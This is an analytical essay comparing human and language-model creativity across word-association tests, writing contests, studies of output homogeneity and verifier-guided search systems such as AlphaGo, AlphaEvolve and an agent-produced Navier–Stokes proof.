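To score a list, a program represents each word as a long series of numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in a huge amount of text. It then calculates the similarity of every pair of words. Two words with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated words have one close to 0. The score is

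DAT score = 100 × (1 − average similarity).

If a list had only three words, with pair similarities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the average similarity would be 0.20 and the score would be 100 × (1 − 0.20) = 80. The real test uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) report in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that scores typically fall between 50 and 100.

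### What a high score means for a machine

People with high DAT scores also tend to do well on the AUT and on puzzles that require insight. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* cites research linking similar measures to real-world creative behaviour. A high score is therefore some evidence that a person is creative, but it is far from a guarantee, because scores on different creativity tests don't correlate closely.

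The same DAT score may mean much less for a machine than for a person. The test is informative about people because whatever helps them think of distant words presumably helps them think of other new ideas too. A program might get a high score in some other way that doesn't help it with new ideas.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* compared language models on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) with a program that picks nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. No model tested beat the program's average score at any temperature. Most of the models did better when told simply to maximise their DAT score, without the usual request for words that differ from each other. The paper concludes that the DAT is not a valid test of creativity in language models.

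The random program may have had an unfair advantage, because the usual instructions forbid technical terms and its word list did not exclude them. Its success still shows that a high score doesn't require creativity. In their own test, the same researchers asked for words that also relate to a cue, which removes most of the program's advantage because a random noun is rarely closely related to the cue.

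Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked that the models were not just listing words at random. Every model scored lower when asked for ten words without being told to make them different. This shows that the models were following the instructions, but not that they have the wider ability that a high score indicates in a person.

A model may also have been trained on people's earlier answers to a test. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, think this very likely for the AUT. A model could then repeat a clever use for a candle that a volunteer thought of years ago. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing new tasks and keeping them secret until the test.

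### Above the average person but below the top half

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. The people came from five English-speaking countries and were split equally between men and women and among five age groups. Each model took the test 500 times, each time in a new conversation.

Several models scored above the human average. In the main comparison, GPT-4 scored above it and Google's GeminiPro roughly equalled it. But no model's average was higher than the average for the top half of people, and the gap was larger for the top quarter and larger still for the top tenth. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues concluded that current AI is unlikely to replace people in the most demanding creative jobs.

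This comparison favors people, because the researchers chose the top half of people by their scores on the same test but averaged all of each model's valid answers. If a thousand people and a thousand machines each rolled a die, both groups would average about 3.5. But the top half of the people's rolls would be fours, fives and sixes, with an average of about 5. The machines' average would be well below that, even though all the dice were the same.

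People who do well on the DAT once tend to do well again, so some of the gap between the high scorers and the models is probably real. But it would probably shrink if the high scorers took the test a second time. If the correlation between two attempts were 0.7, for example, people who beat the average by 5 points the first time would beat it by about 3.5 points the second time. A fairer study would pick out the best people with one test and compare them with the models on another, or compare the top half of people's answers with the top half of a model's.

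A model that scores "below the top half" can still outscore most people, because the comparison is with the top half's average. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is higher than about 79 percent of all scores. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at the highest temperature that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried, which was better than 72 percent of people.

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported an even higher rank for GPT-4, which outscored 96 percent of people when it always chose the most probable token. They found that raising the temperature did not improve GPT-4's score, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it did. A model's percentile evidently depends a lot on its settings and on the people it is compared with.

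The conclusion about jobs goes beyond the evidence. The researchers didn't know their volunteers' occupations, and they call it speculation that the top scorers include many writers and artists. The newest models they tested were also almost a year and a half older than the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, both of which appear in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). Those later models might score higher, but newer models don't always do so. GPT-4-turbo did much worse on the DAT than the older GPT-4.

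### A study that found no average advantage

A second large study used the same test and found models no more creative than people on average. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) released it as a preprint, and Nature Human Behaviour published it in 2026 as *Human versus Machine Creativity*. It compared answers from about 10,000 people in Asia, North America, Europe and Australia with about 200,000 answers from language models. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Beating the Bot* (2026), both groups averaged about 79. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and the models' from 70 to 85.

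The two studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reported each model separately and found some above the human average and some below it, so a group of models could easily score about the same as people on average. The human samples also differed. The 100,000 people in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study lived in English-speaking countries and had found the DAT's website through the news, social media or friends, while Wang and colleagues recruited more internationally.

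The choice of models and prompts probably matters too. Wang and colleagues' preprint dates from September 2024, so the models in that version are at least two years behind those of late 2026. They found that scores fell when they told models to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised the scores of two models by telling them to choose words with varied etymologies. Researchers might therefore reach different conclusions depending on which kind of prompt they tried.

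Haipeng Shen, one of the researchers, gave the university's magazine a simpler explanation for the equal averages. Language models learn from people, he said, so "on average, they should score the same as us". But the text they learn from isn't a collection of average people's DAT answers, and developers train models further to follow instructions well. GPT-4's above-average score in the other study also suggests that models don't always match the human average.

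Both studies found that the best human scores were higher than the models'. Wang and colleagues' evidence for this is stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing selected people with unselected machine answers. If people and models had the same spread of scores, the highest would probably be among the 200,000 machine answers, not the 10,000 human ones. Instead, the highest human scores were about 10 points above the highest machine scores.

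If the two teams' scores are comparable, 85 is not a ceiling for models, since GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at high temperature and some of its lists must have scored above 85. Human scores varied widely, and the lowest were about 35 points below the models' lowest. This range supports the view that humanity as a whole has more variety, which the models' habit of repeating words also suggests, but not the view that any given person is more creative than a model.

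*Beating the Bot* also reports the researchers' view that AI cannot yet innovate or create new knowledge. The DAT can't show this, because it only asks people and models to list unrelated nouns. If a high score is weak evidence about a machine's creativity, so is a mediocre one.

### More time and better instructions

Machines outscored people in some early tests that made it hard for people to do well. In a 2023 experiment by Koivisto and Grassini, people had 30 seconds to think of and type creative uses for an object, and were told that quality mattered more than quantity. Chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or surpassed theirs.

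Carolus and colleagues repeated this experiment with 100 people in January 2024. Half of them took the original version. The other half had two minutes for each object and were told that quality and quantity both mattered. The researchers gave the corresponding instructions to four chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, Copy.ai and Google's Bard. In the original version, Bard produced no usable answers.

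When people had 30 seconds, their best answers were less original than the chatbots' best. Their best answers improved enough with two minutes that the difference was no longer statistically significant. This held for semantic distance and for the ratings of judges who didn't know which answers came from machines. More time lets people write more answers, which gives them more chances of a very good one, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of answers.

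The chatbots' average answer was still more original in both versions, so the extra time only narrowed the gap. With 50 people in each group, a real difference could also fail to reach statistical significance. The judges often disagreed, too. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The chatbots did better in a second experiment, which tested convergent thinking, the ability to find a single correct answer. People saw three words, such as "flake", "mobile" and "cone", and had 15 seconds to find a word that goes with all of them, here "snow". They solved an average of 13.2 of 30 puzzles, while ChatGPT with GPT-4 solved 24.2 and Bard only 3.9. Puzzles like this suit software that learns which words occur together, and some of the answers may have been in its training data. The chatbots in both experiments were nearly three years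 older than the models of late 2026.

In a Penn State *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) describes an experiment in which 68 pairs of people tended to be more creative in brainstorming and creative writing tasks than 72 people who each worked with an AI. The people with AI produced more, but the human pairs had more diverse ideas, and the benefit of a human partner grew as the work went on. This is evidence that people make better partners than AI in such tasks, though it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

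*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviewed comparisons of people and models on divergent thinking tests and found that the results conflict, probably because the methods differ. Such differences can have a large effect. In the experiment by Carolus and colleagues, an extra 90 seconds helped turn a clear defeat into a near tie.

### Trained writers against language models

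Judging finished work avoids some of these problems, because a good story is worth having whatever ability produced it. Automatic measures are not much help here. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used two to compare film synopses, and people's synopses scored higher for variety of ideas but lower for avoiding repetition. Neither measure shows whether a synopsis makes anyone want to see the film.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, used human judges. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the highest American degree for practising writers. Several had won prizes or signed contracts with major publishers. The researchers asked them to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han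 Kang, following a detailed description of what should happen in it.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task. In the first round, they received only instructions and some examples. For the second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one machine passage at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

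The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the machine's passages, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human ones.

| Readers | Model | Style | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General | Prompted only | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look bigger than it is. The trained readers' odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the fine-tuned model's passage about 74 percent of the time. The odds of choosing the model's passage are then 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85, the odds of choosing the human's are 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35, and the ratio between them is about eight. For quality, the trained readers' odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to 58 percent, and the general readers' 5.42 to 70 percent.

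*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports how expert judges and 131 general readers chose between passages by people and by language models. The experts chose the human passage 82.7 percent of the time when the models had only a prompt, but chose the machine's passage 62 percent of the time after the models were fine-tuned.

The trained readers' first verdict fits the common complaint that AI prose is bland and full of clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the trained readers liked a passage less if Pangram scored it as more machine-like. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, explained only about 16 percent of that connection, so the trained readers must have objected to other things too.

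General readers agreed with one another about quality little more than would be expected by chance, whereas the trained readers agreed fairly well. General readers explained their choices by citing clarity, flow and emotional effect, while the trained readers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model, so the result holds even if a defender of human creativity reasonably gives more weight to the trained readers.

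This result casts doubt on Cropley's claim that language models can't rise above the boundary between amateur and professional work. The fine-tuned model was an ordinary language model with extra training, and it beat writers at or near a professional standard. Readers preferred its writing to the human passages for 28 of the 30 authors, although the difference was statistically clear for only 21.

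But the contest tested only part of what a writer does. The people and the models were given the events to describe and a famous author's style to imitate, so they didn't have to invent a voice or decide what was worth writing about. The contest probably also favoured the model, which had trained on everything the author had published, because few writers know another author's complete works that well. Margaret Atwood herself did not compete, and beating other people's imitations of her is much easier than writing a new book that people will want to imitate.

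Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time could not control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words. They call it "merely a matter of time" before models can, but their experiment does not test that prediction.

The three models date from 2024, so they are more than two years older than those of late 2026. The prompted models' defeat may be out of date, because a newer model might write better from a prompt alone. The models' age doesn't weaken the fine-tuned model's victory in the same way. If a 2024 model could beat trained writers at this task, then people don't always do better creative work than machines, at least when the work is a short passage in somebody else's style.

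Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred passages by AI. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Some also came to think that the purpose of writing lay less in the quality of the result and more in the process and the writer's intentions. In effect, they moved from the performance reading of human creativity to the authorship reading. That may be a wise view of why people should write, but they adopted it after their own judgements had contradicted the performance claim.

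### Preferring a text and recognising its maker

The New York Times ran a much larger comparison as an online quiz in March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by an AI. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI's passages. SmarterX concludes that "the writing gap has closed".

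The quiz can't support such a broad conclusion because it used only five pairs of passages. Its 86,000 readers make it a very precise measure of opinion about those pairs, but not about AI writing in general. The selection was also odd. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI, Claude, chose the human passages itself before writing its own versions, and that not all of the human passages were especially good. Still, the result is not unusual. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, an essay by a journalist unimpressed by such quizzes, accepts that non-experts consistently prefer AI text by a modest margin.

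Many studies of poetry instead test whether readers can tell if a person or a model wrote a poem. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a model developed through a poetry workshop. They judged the established poets' work to be human 54 percent of the time and the model's 52 percent of the time. With 150 judgements for each group of poems, this two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

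*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) tested whether 16 readers who knew something about poetry and AI writing could tell AI poems from human ones. They were right 44.7 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Three-quarters of the judgements concerned AI poems, so a reader who called every poem AI-made would have been right 75 percent of the time. The study concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance with human poets". But readers who can't tell who made a poem may still think one poem better than another, and their mistakes may partly reflect a lack of skill.

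Computer poetry could also pass as human before today's models. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes a 2018 test of a far more primitive program called Deepspeare. Online workers could tell its poems from human ones only 53 percent of the time. Its poems did better on rhyme and metre, but the human poems did better on emotion and readability. The study also describes an experiment in which the haiku that readers found most beautiful were by AI with some human intervention. This suggests that a person who chooses well what to keep can improve AI poems, even when readers can't tell who wrote them.

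The leading models of late 2026 can often recognise AI writing even where people can't. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98 percent of the short stories, news articles, opinion pieces and other texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So AI prose still has recognisable habits, but these aren't necessarily faults, since many great novelists are also recognisable from a page.

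According to the same study, the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI to write the story. The accusation is not evidence that this happened. If it were true, the prize would have been an accidental blind test of a complete story, rather than a short imitation, by judges looking for the best work.

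## Why machine answers resemble one another

In blind comparisons, judges rate one answer at a time, so the results can't show whether a model would give much the same answer again. Homogeneity, the similarity of many machine answers to one another, matters little to someone who needs one good idea, but it matters a great deal in a comparison with humanity as a whole. A million people working on a problem draw on different experiences, while a million copies of a chatbot may add little to one copy's answer.

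### Original once, repeated a thousand times

The score on the Divergent Association Task depends only on how far apart the words in one list are. A model that gave the same excellent list 500 times would get the same average as one that gave 500 different excellent lists. The published data are close to the first case. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90 percent of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4, which outscored the average person, used "microscope" in 70 percent of its lists and "elephant" in 60 percent. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in only 1.4 percent of them.

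Two randomly chosen GPT-4-turbo lists will both contain "ocean" at least 81 percent of the time (0.9² = 0.81), while two human lists will both contain "car" about once in 5,000 times.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the human lists came from 100,000 people and each model's lists came from one model. A person who took the test 500 times with no memory of earlier attempts might have favourite words too. Wenger and Kenett made a fairer comparison, between many people and a broad range of models, in a 2026 paper described in Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. On several creativity tasks, different models' answers resembled one another far more than different people's answers did. Switching chatbots may therefore add less variety than users expect.

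### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar chatbots' answers are, using Infinity-Chat100, a set of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each model and scored their similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

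*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures overstate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent for all pairs in one of their experiments, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

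A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared models with people by counting ideas instead of relying on similarity scores. Such scores can mislead because people phrase the same idea in many ways, while a model describes different ideas in the same style. For example, two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71.

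Researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten ideas in each of 99 separate conversations. They then sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89, so GPT-4o's ideas were less varied in substance, not just in wording.

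### Three years of models

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University examined whether this homogeneity is increasing. They tested 68 models released by 12 providers between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the Infinity-Chat100 requests and completed an Alternate Uses Task with ten objects, such as a shoe and a hammer.

The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period. For each pair, they calculated the distance between the two answers to each prompt (1 minus their similarity) and averaged the distances. Some providers had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each family in each period.

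On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat100, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell on both sets of prompts in all 1,000 repetitions.

The study has several limits. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much its answers would vary over many attempts. The earliest periods contain few models, and those models influence the trend most. Some providers may also have trained their models on other providers' output, which the analysis can't detect. For the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers compared whole lists of uses, so models might look more alike merely because they had come to format their lists similarly.

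The study measures how similar different models' answers are, not how good they are. If every model learned to suggest the same brilliant use for a shoe, the distance between their answers would fall to zero even though every answer had improved. The results suggest that asking a second company's model adds less variety than it used to, but Patel and colleagues go too far when they say the results suggest that models are becoming less creative.

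Deng and colleagues found a similar change with their own method. They took the first idea from each conversation, put these ideas into random groups of ten, and counted how many of 28 categories each group covered. Groups of human ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model.

### When many people use the same chatbot

This similarity can also spread to people's work. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT and submitted one idea each. In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, and that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze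 Castle". According to Penn Today, the people who worked without help produced only unique ideas.

The 94 percent means that nearly every idea overlapped with somebody else's, not that nearly everyone had the same idea. Such overlap becomes more likely as a group grows, so the contrast with the unaided group is more informative than the percentage. The models were also old. Axios' *Study* reports that the participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's.

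Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found the same tension in fiction. They had people write very short stories and gave some of them access to story ideas from a language model. The published data contain 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers benefited most. But those stories were more similar to one another.

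Each writer therefore has a reason to use the model, even though readers end up with less variety. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* warns that writers who see their ratings rise may use AI more, which would reduce variety further. A defender of human creativity can fairly cite this as a drawback of AI, but it isn't evidence that people write better stories without AI, since readers preferred the stories written with its help.

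### Where the sameness comes from

Deng and colleagues trace much of the similarity to how a model combines what people know. Each person knows a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest an app that plans hikes around bird migrations, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. Training merges text by millions of such people into one set of probabilities that every new conversation starts from. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the lack of variety is unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution".

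That explains why copies of one model agree, but different companies' models agree too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train on some of the same data or on other models' output. They say the cause remains unclear because companies don't publish the details of their training.

Training on human preferences probably makes a model's answers even more alike. The people who rate the answers tend to favour familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer such text even when the answers are equally correct, and adds that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect.

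A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60 percent of its answers, to a thief in 30 percent and to a weaver in 10 percent. If preference training has the same effect as squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 percent, they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Squaring and rescaling again raises the river to 94 percent. The model can still produce the other metaphors but rarely does.

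Earlier ideas in a conversation can also limit later ones, because the model's input includes them when it generates the next. If the first product is a device that tracks progress, many of the others may track progress too. But Deng and colleagues found that people's earlier ideas limit their later ones just as much. Over ten ideas, people and GPT-4o both added about 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible three, though they differed in where they started.

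### Remedies and their measured effects

Raising a model's temperature makes its word choices more random. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that this made GPT-4 repeat itself less on the Divergent Association Task, which asks only for single words. But a high temperature can turn longer text into nonsense. Deng and colleagues found that at a temperature of 2, GPT-4o's product ideas were often too garbled to classify.

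They had more success with instructions. In some conversations, they told GPT-4o to answer as a famous fitness entrepreneur, and in others as an ordinary person, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding". They also asked it to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the products. The table shows how many combinations the ideas covered.

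| Method | Ideas in each group | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 990 | 89 | 208 |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 990 | 97 | 208 |
| Roles of famous entrepreneurs | 990 | 164 | 208 |
| Roles of ordinary people | 990 | 208 | 208 |
| Titles first, then revision | 830 | 152 | 196 |
| Ordinary roles and revision | 830 | 240 | 196 |

With both methods together, GPT-4o covered 22 percent more combinations than people did. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the methods ranked in the same order. The gain from revision was smaller when GPT-4o gave its ideas one at a time, as the people in the table had done.

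Deng and colleagues also asked 83 people to write titles first and revise them, and they covered only 184 combinations. The researchers conclude that such instructions help models but not people. However, they told people to make each idea as different as possible from its first version, while they told the model to make the ideas more distinct from one another. People might have done better with the model's instruction.

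Simpler changes of wording have achieved less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. When they told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the variety of ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas per topic to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

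Another method, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each, then draw one of them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 87 percent with verbalized sampling and 93 percent without it.

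Developers can also change the training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too uniform for their task and others too varied, and that further training on examples can move both kinds towards the desired variety. Rewards for originality, such as the one Franceschelli and Musolesi designed, can also increase variety, but probably reduce quality somewhat.

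### Whether the sameness will last

The Axios article concludes that AI's output "will always be more narrow than humans brainstorming together". The experiment by Deng and colleagues is strong evidence against "always". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced more varied ideas than a group of people once it had different starting points and instructions to revise. The model was already capable of this variety but did not show it by default.

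The researchers drew the roles at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 synthetic identities, and a program could do the same for every conversation. A defender can object that the variety came from the roles and not from the model, but people also get their starting points from outside themselves, through their upbringing, work and friends.

A better objection is that the experiment included only 83 people, so it doesn't show whether a model would produce as much variety as millions of people, who also keep having new experiences. It covered one kind of product, and it counted categories without measuring the quality of the ideas. A group of machines could match people's variety and still miss the few ideas that turn out to matter.

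The similarity of machine answers is therefore better evidence that humans are more creative today than that they always will be. Still, the similarity probably won't disappear by itself. Deng and colleagues suspect that training models to be reliable and to follow instructions pushes them towards the same starting points. Most customers want reliable models, so companies may keep selling chatbots that give similar answers even if engineers know how to make them differ.

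## New results by machines in games, mathematics and science

A model whose answers mostly resemble one another can still help people find something new if a program tests the answers and discards the failures. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve on this idea. In the autumn of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also produced computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These results bear directly on the claim when it is read as a claim about performance, because people had tried the same problems and failed. How much they count against it depends on who chose the problem, who recognised that the result was valuable, and whether the solution needed a new concept.

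### How search with a verifier works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. A program proposes many candidates, such as moves, designs or pieces of code.
2. A verifier scores each one.
3. The program keeps the best candidates, and often some unusual ones that score fairly well.
4. It varies or combines these to make new candidates, then returns to step 2.

The genetic algorithms that Boden described use random changes. A language model can instead suggest changes that a knowledgeable programmer might try, so fewer of them are useless.

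A program needs far fewer attempts if it keeps partial successes. Suppose a design needs 20 improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one. The chance of making all 20 in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if a verifier detects each improvement and the program keeps it, the program needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or about 2,000 in total.

This works only if the score rises with each improvement. A proof checker gives no partial credit for a nearly correct proof, so a system that searches for proofs needs another way to measure its progress. A verifier can also give a high score to a candidate that meets its criteria in a way its designers did not intend.

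### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would rarely have made in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake.

DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a person would play. This network gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

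AlphaGo used these predictions as a guide to which moves to examine. It simulated many continuations of the game, and in each simulation it chose the move m with the highest value of

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / (1 + n(m)).

Q(m) is the average result of the simulations that tried m, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(m) is the predicted probability that a person would play m. N is the number of simulations so far, n(m) is the number that tried m, and c is a constant.

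Suppose c is 5 and P(m) is 1 in 10,000. If no simulation has tried the move, the second part of the formula adds 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. By then, it adds only 0.003 for a popular move with a probability of 0.3 that AlphaGo has tried 500,000 times. The search therefore eventually tries the unlikely move. If the simulations go well, Q(m) rises and the search tries the move more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

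AlphaGo evaluated its simulations partly with a second network, which estimated who would win. These estimates could be wrong, but DeepMind had trained the network on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, so the training had a perfect verifier.

DeepMind chose the game, and the rules of Go defined success, but AlphaGo's calculations favoured move 37 before any commentator saw its value. The move was exploratory in Boden's sense and didn't need a new concept. People can make such discoveries too. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had estimated a human would play about 1 time in 10,000, similar to its estimate for move 37.

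### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, a verifier runs the new version and scores it, and a database stores good versions for the model to build on.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices uses 8 multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

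Saving one multiplication adds up because programmers can apply the method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks. For large n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications then grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81, because log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79 and log₄ 49 ≈ 2.81. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but these are too cumbersome for real computers.

A search program found the method with 48 multiplications. The language model had repeatedly improved that program, and the successful version came after 15 changes. The verifier could check exactly whether a proposed method gave the right product and count its multiplications. People had chosen the problem and set up the verifier, and researchers in the field already knew that 48 would be better than 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters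 of them and beat it on about a fifth.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

AlphaEvolve succeeded on problems where a program could measure small improvements. Proving a famous conjecture is harder to do in steps, and a fixed test in 2026 suggested that models still usually failed at it. For its FrontierMath tests, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, collected 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of them, or about 3 percent, in a run with a fixed budget.

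That month, OpenAI announced a much bigger result by a stronger, unreleased model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under them. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which two of the four official versions of the problem allow.

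Staff began the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned some groups of AI agents to look for a proof for each open prize problem and others to look for a disproof. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had produced about 130 billion tokens.

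People chose the problem and decided to concentrate on it, though the agents' success on the easier problem gave them a reason to. They knew a proof would be valuable because the problem was famous. The agents still had to produce ideas worth developing, even if a defender of human creativity could call this brute force. Ten thousand people writing at random for 88 hours wouldn't have found the proof.

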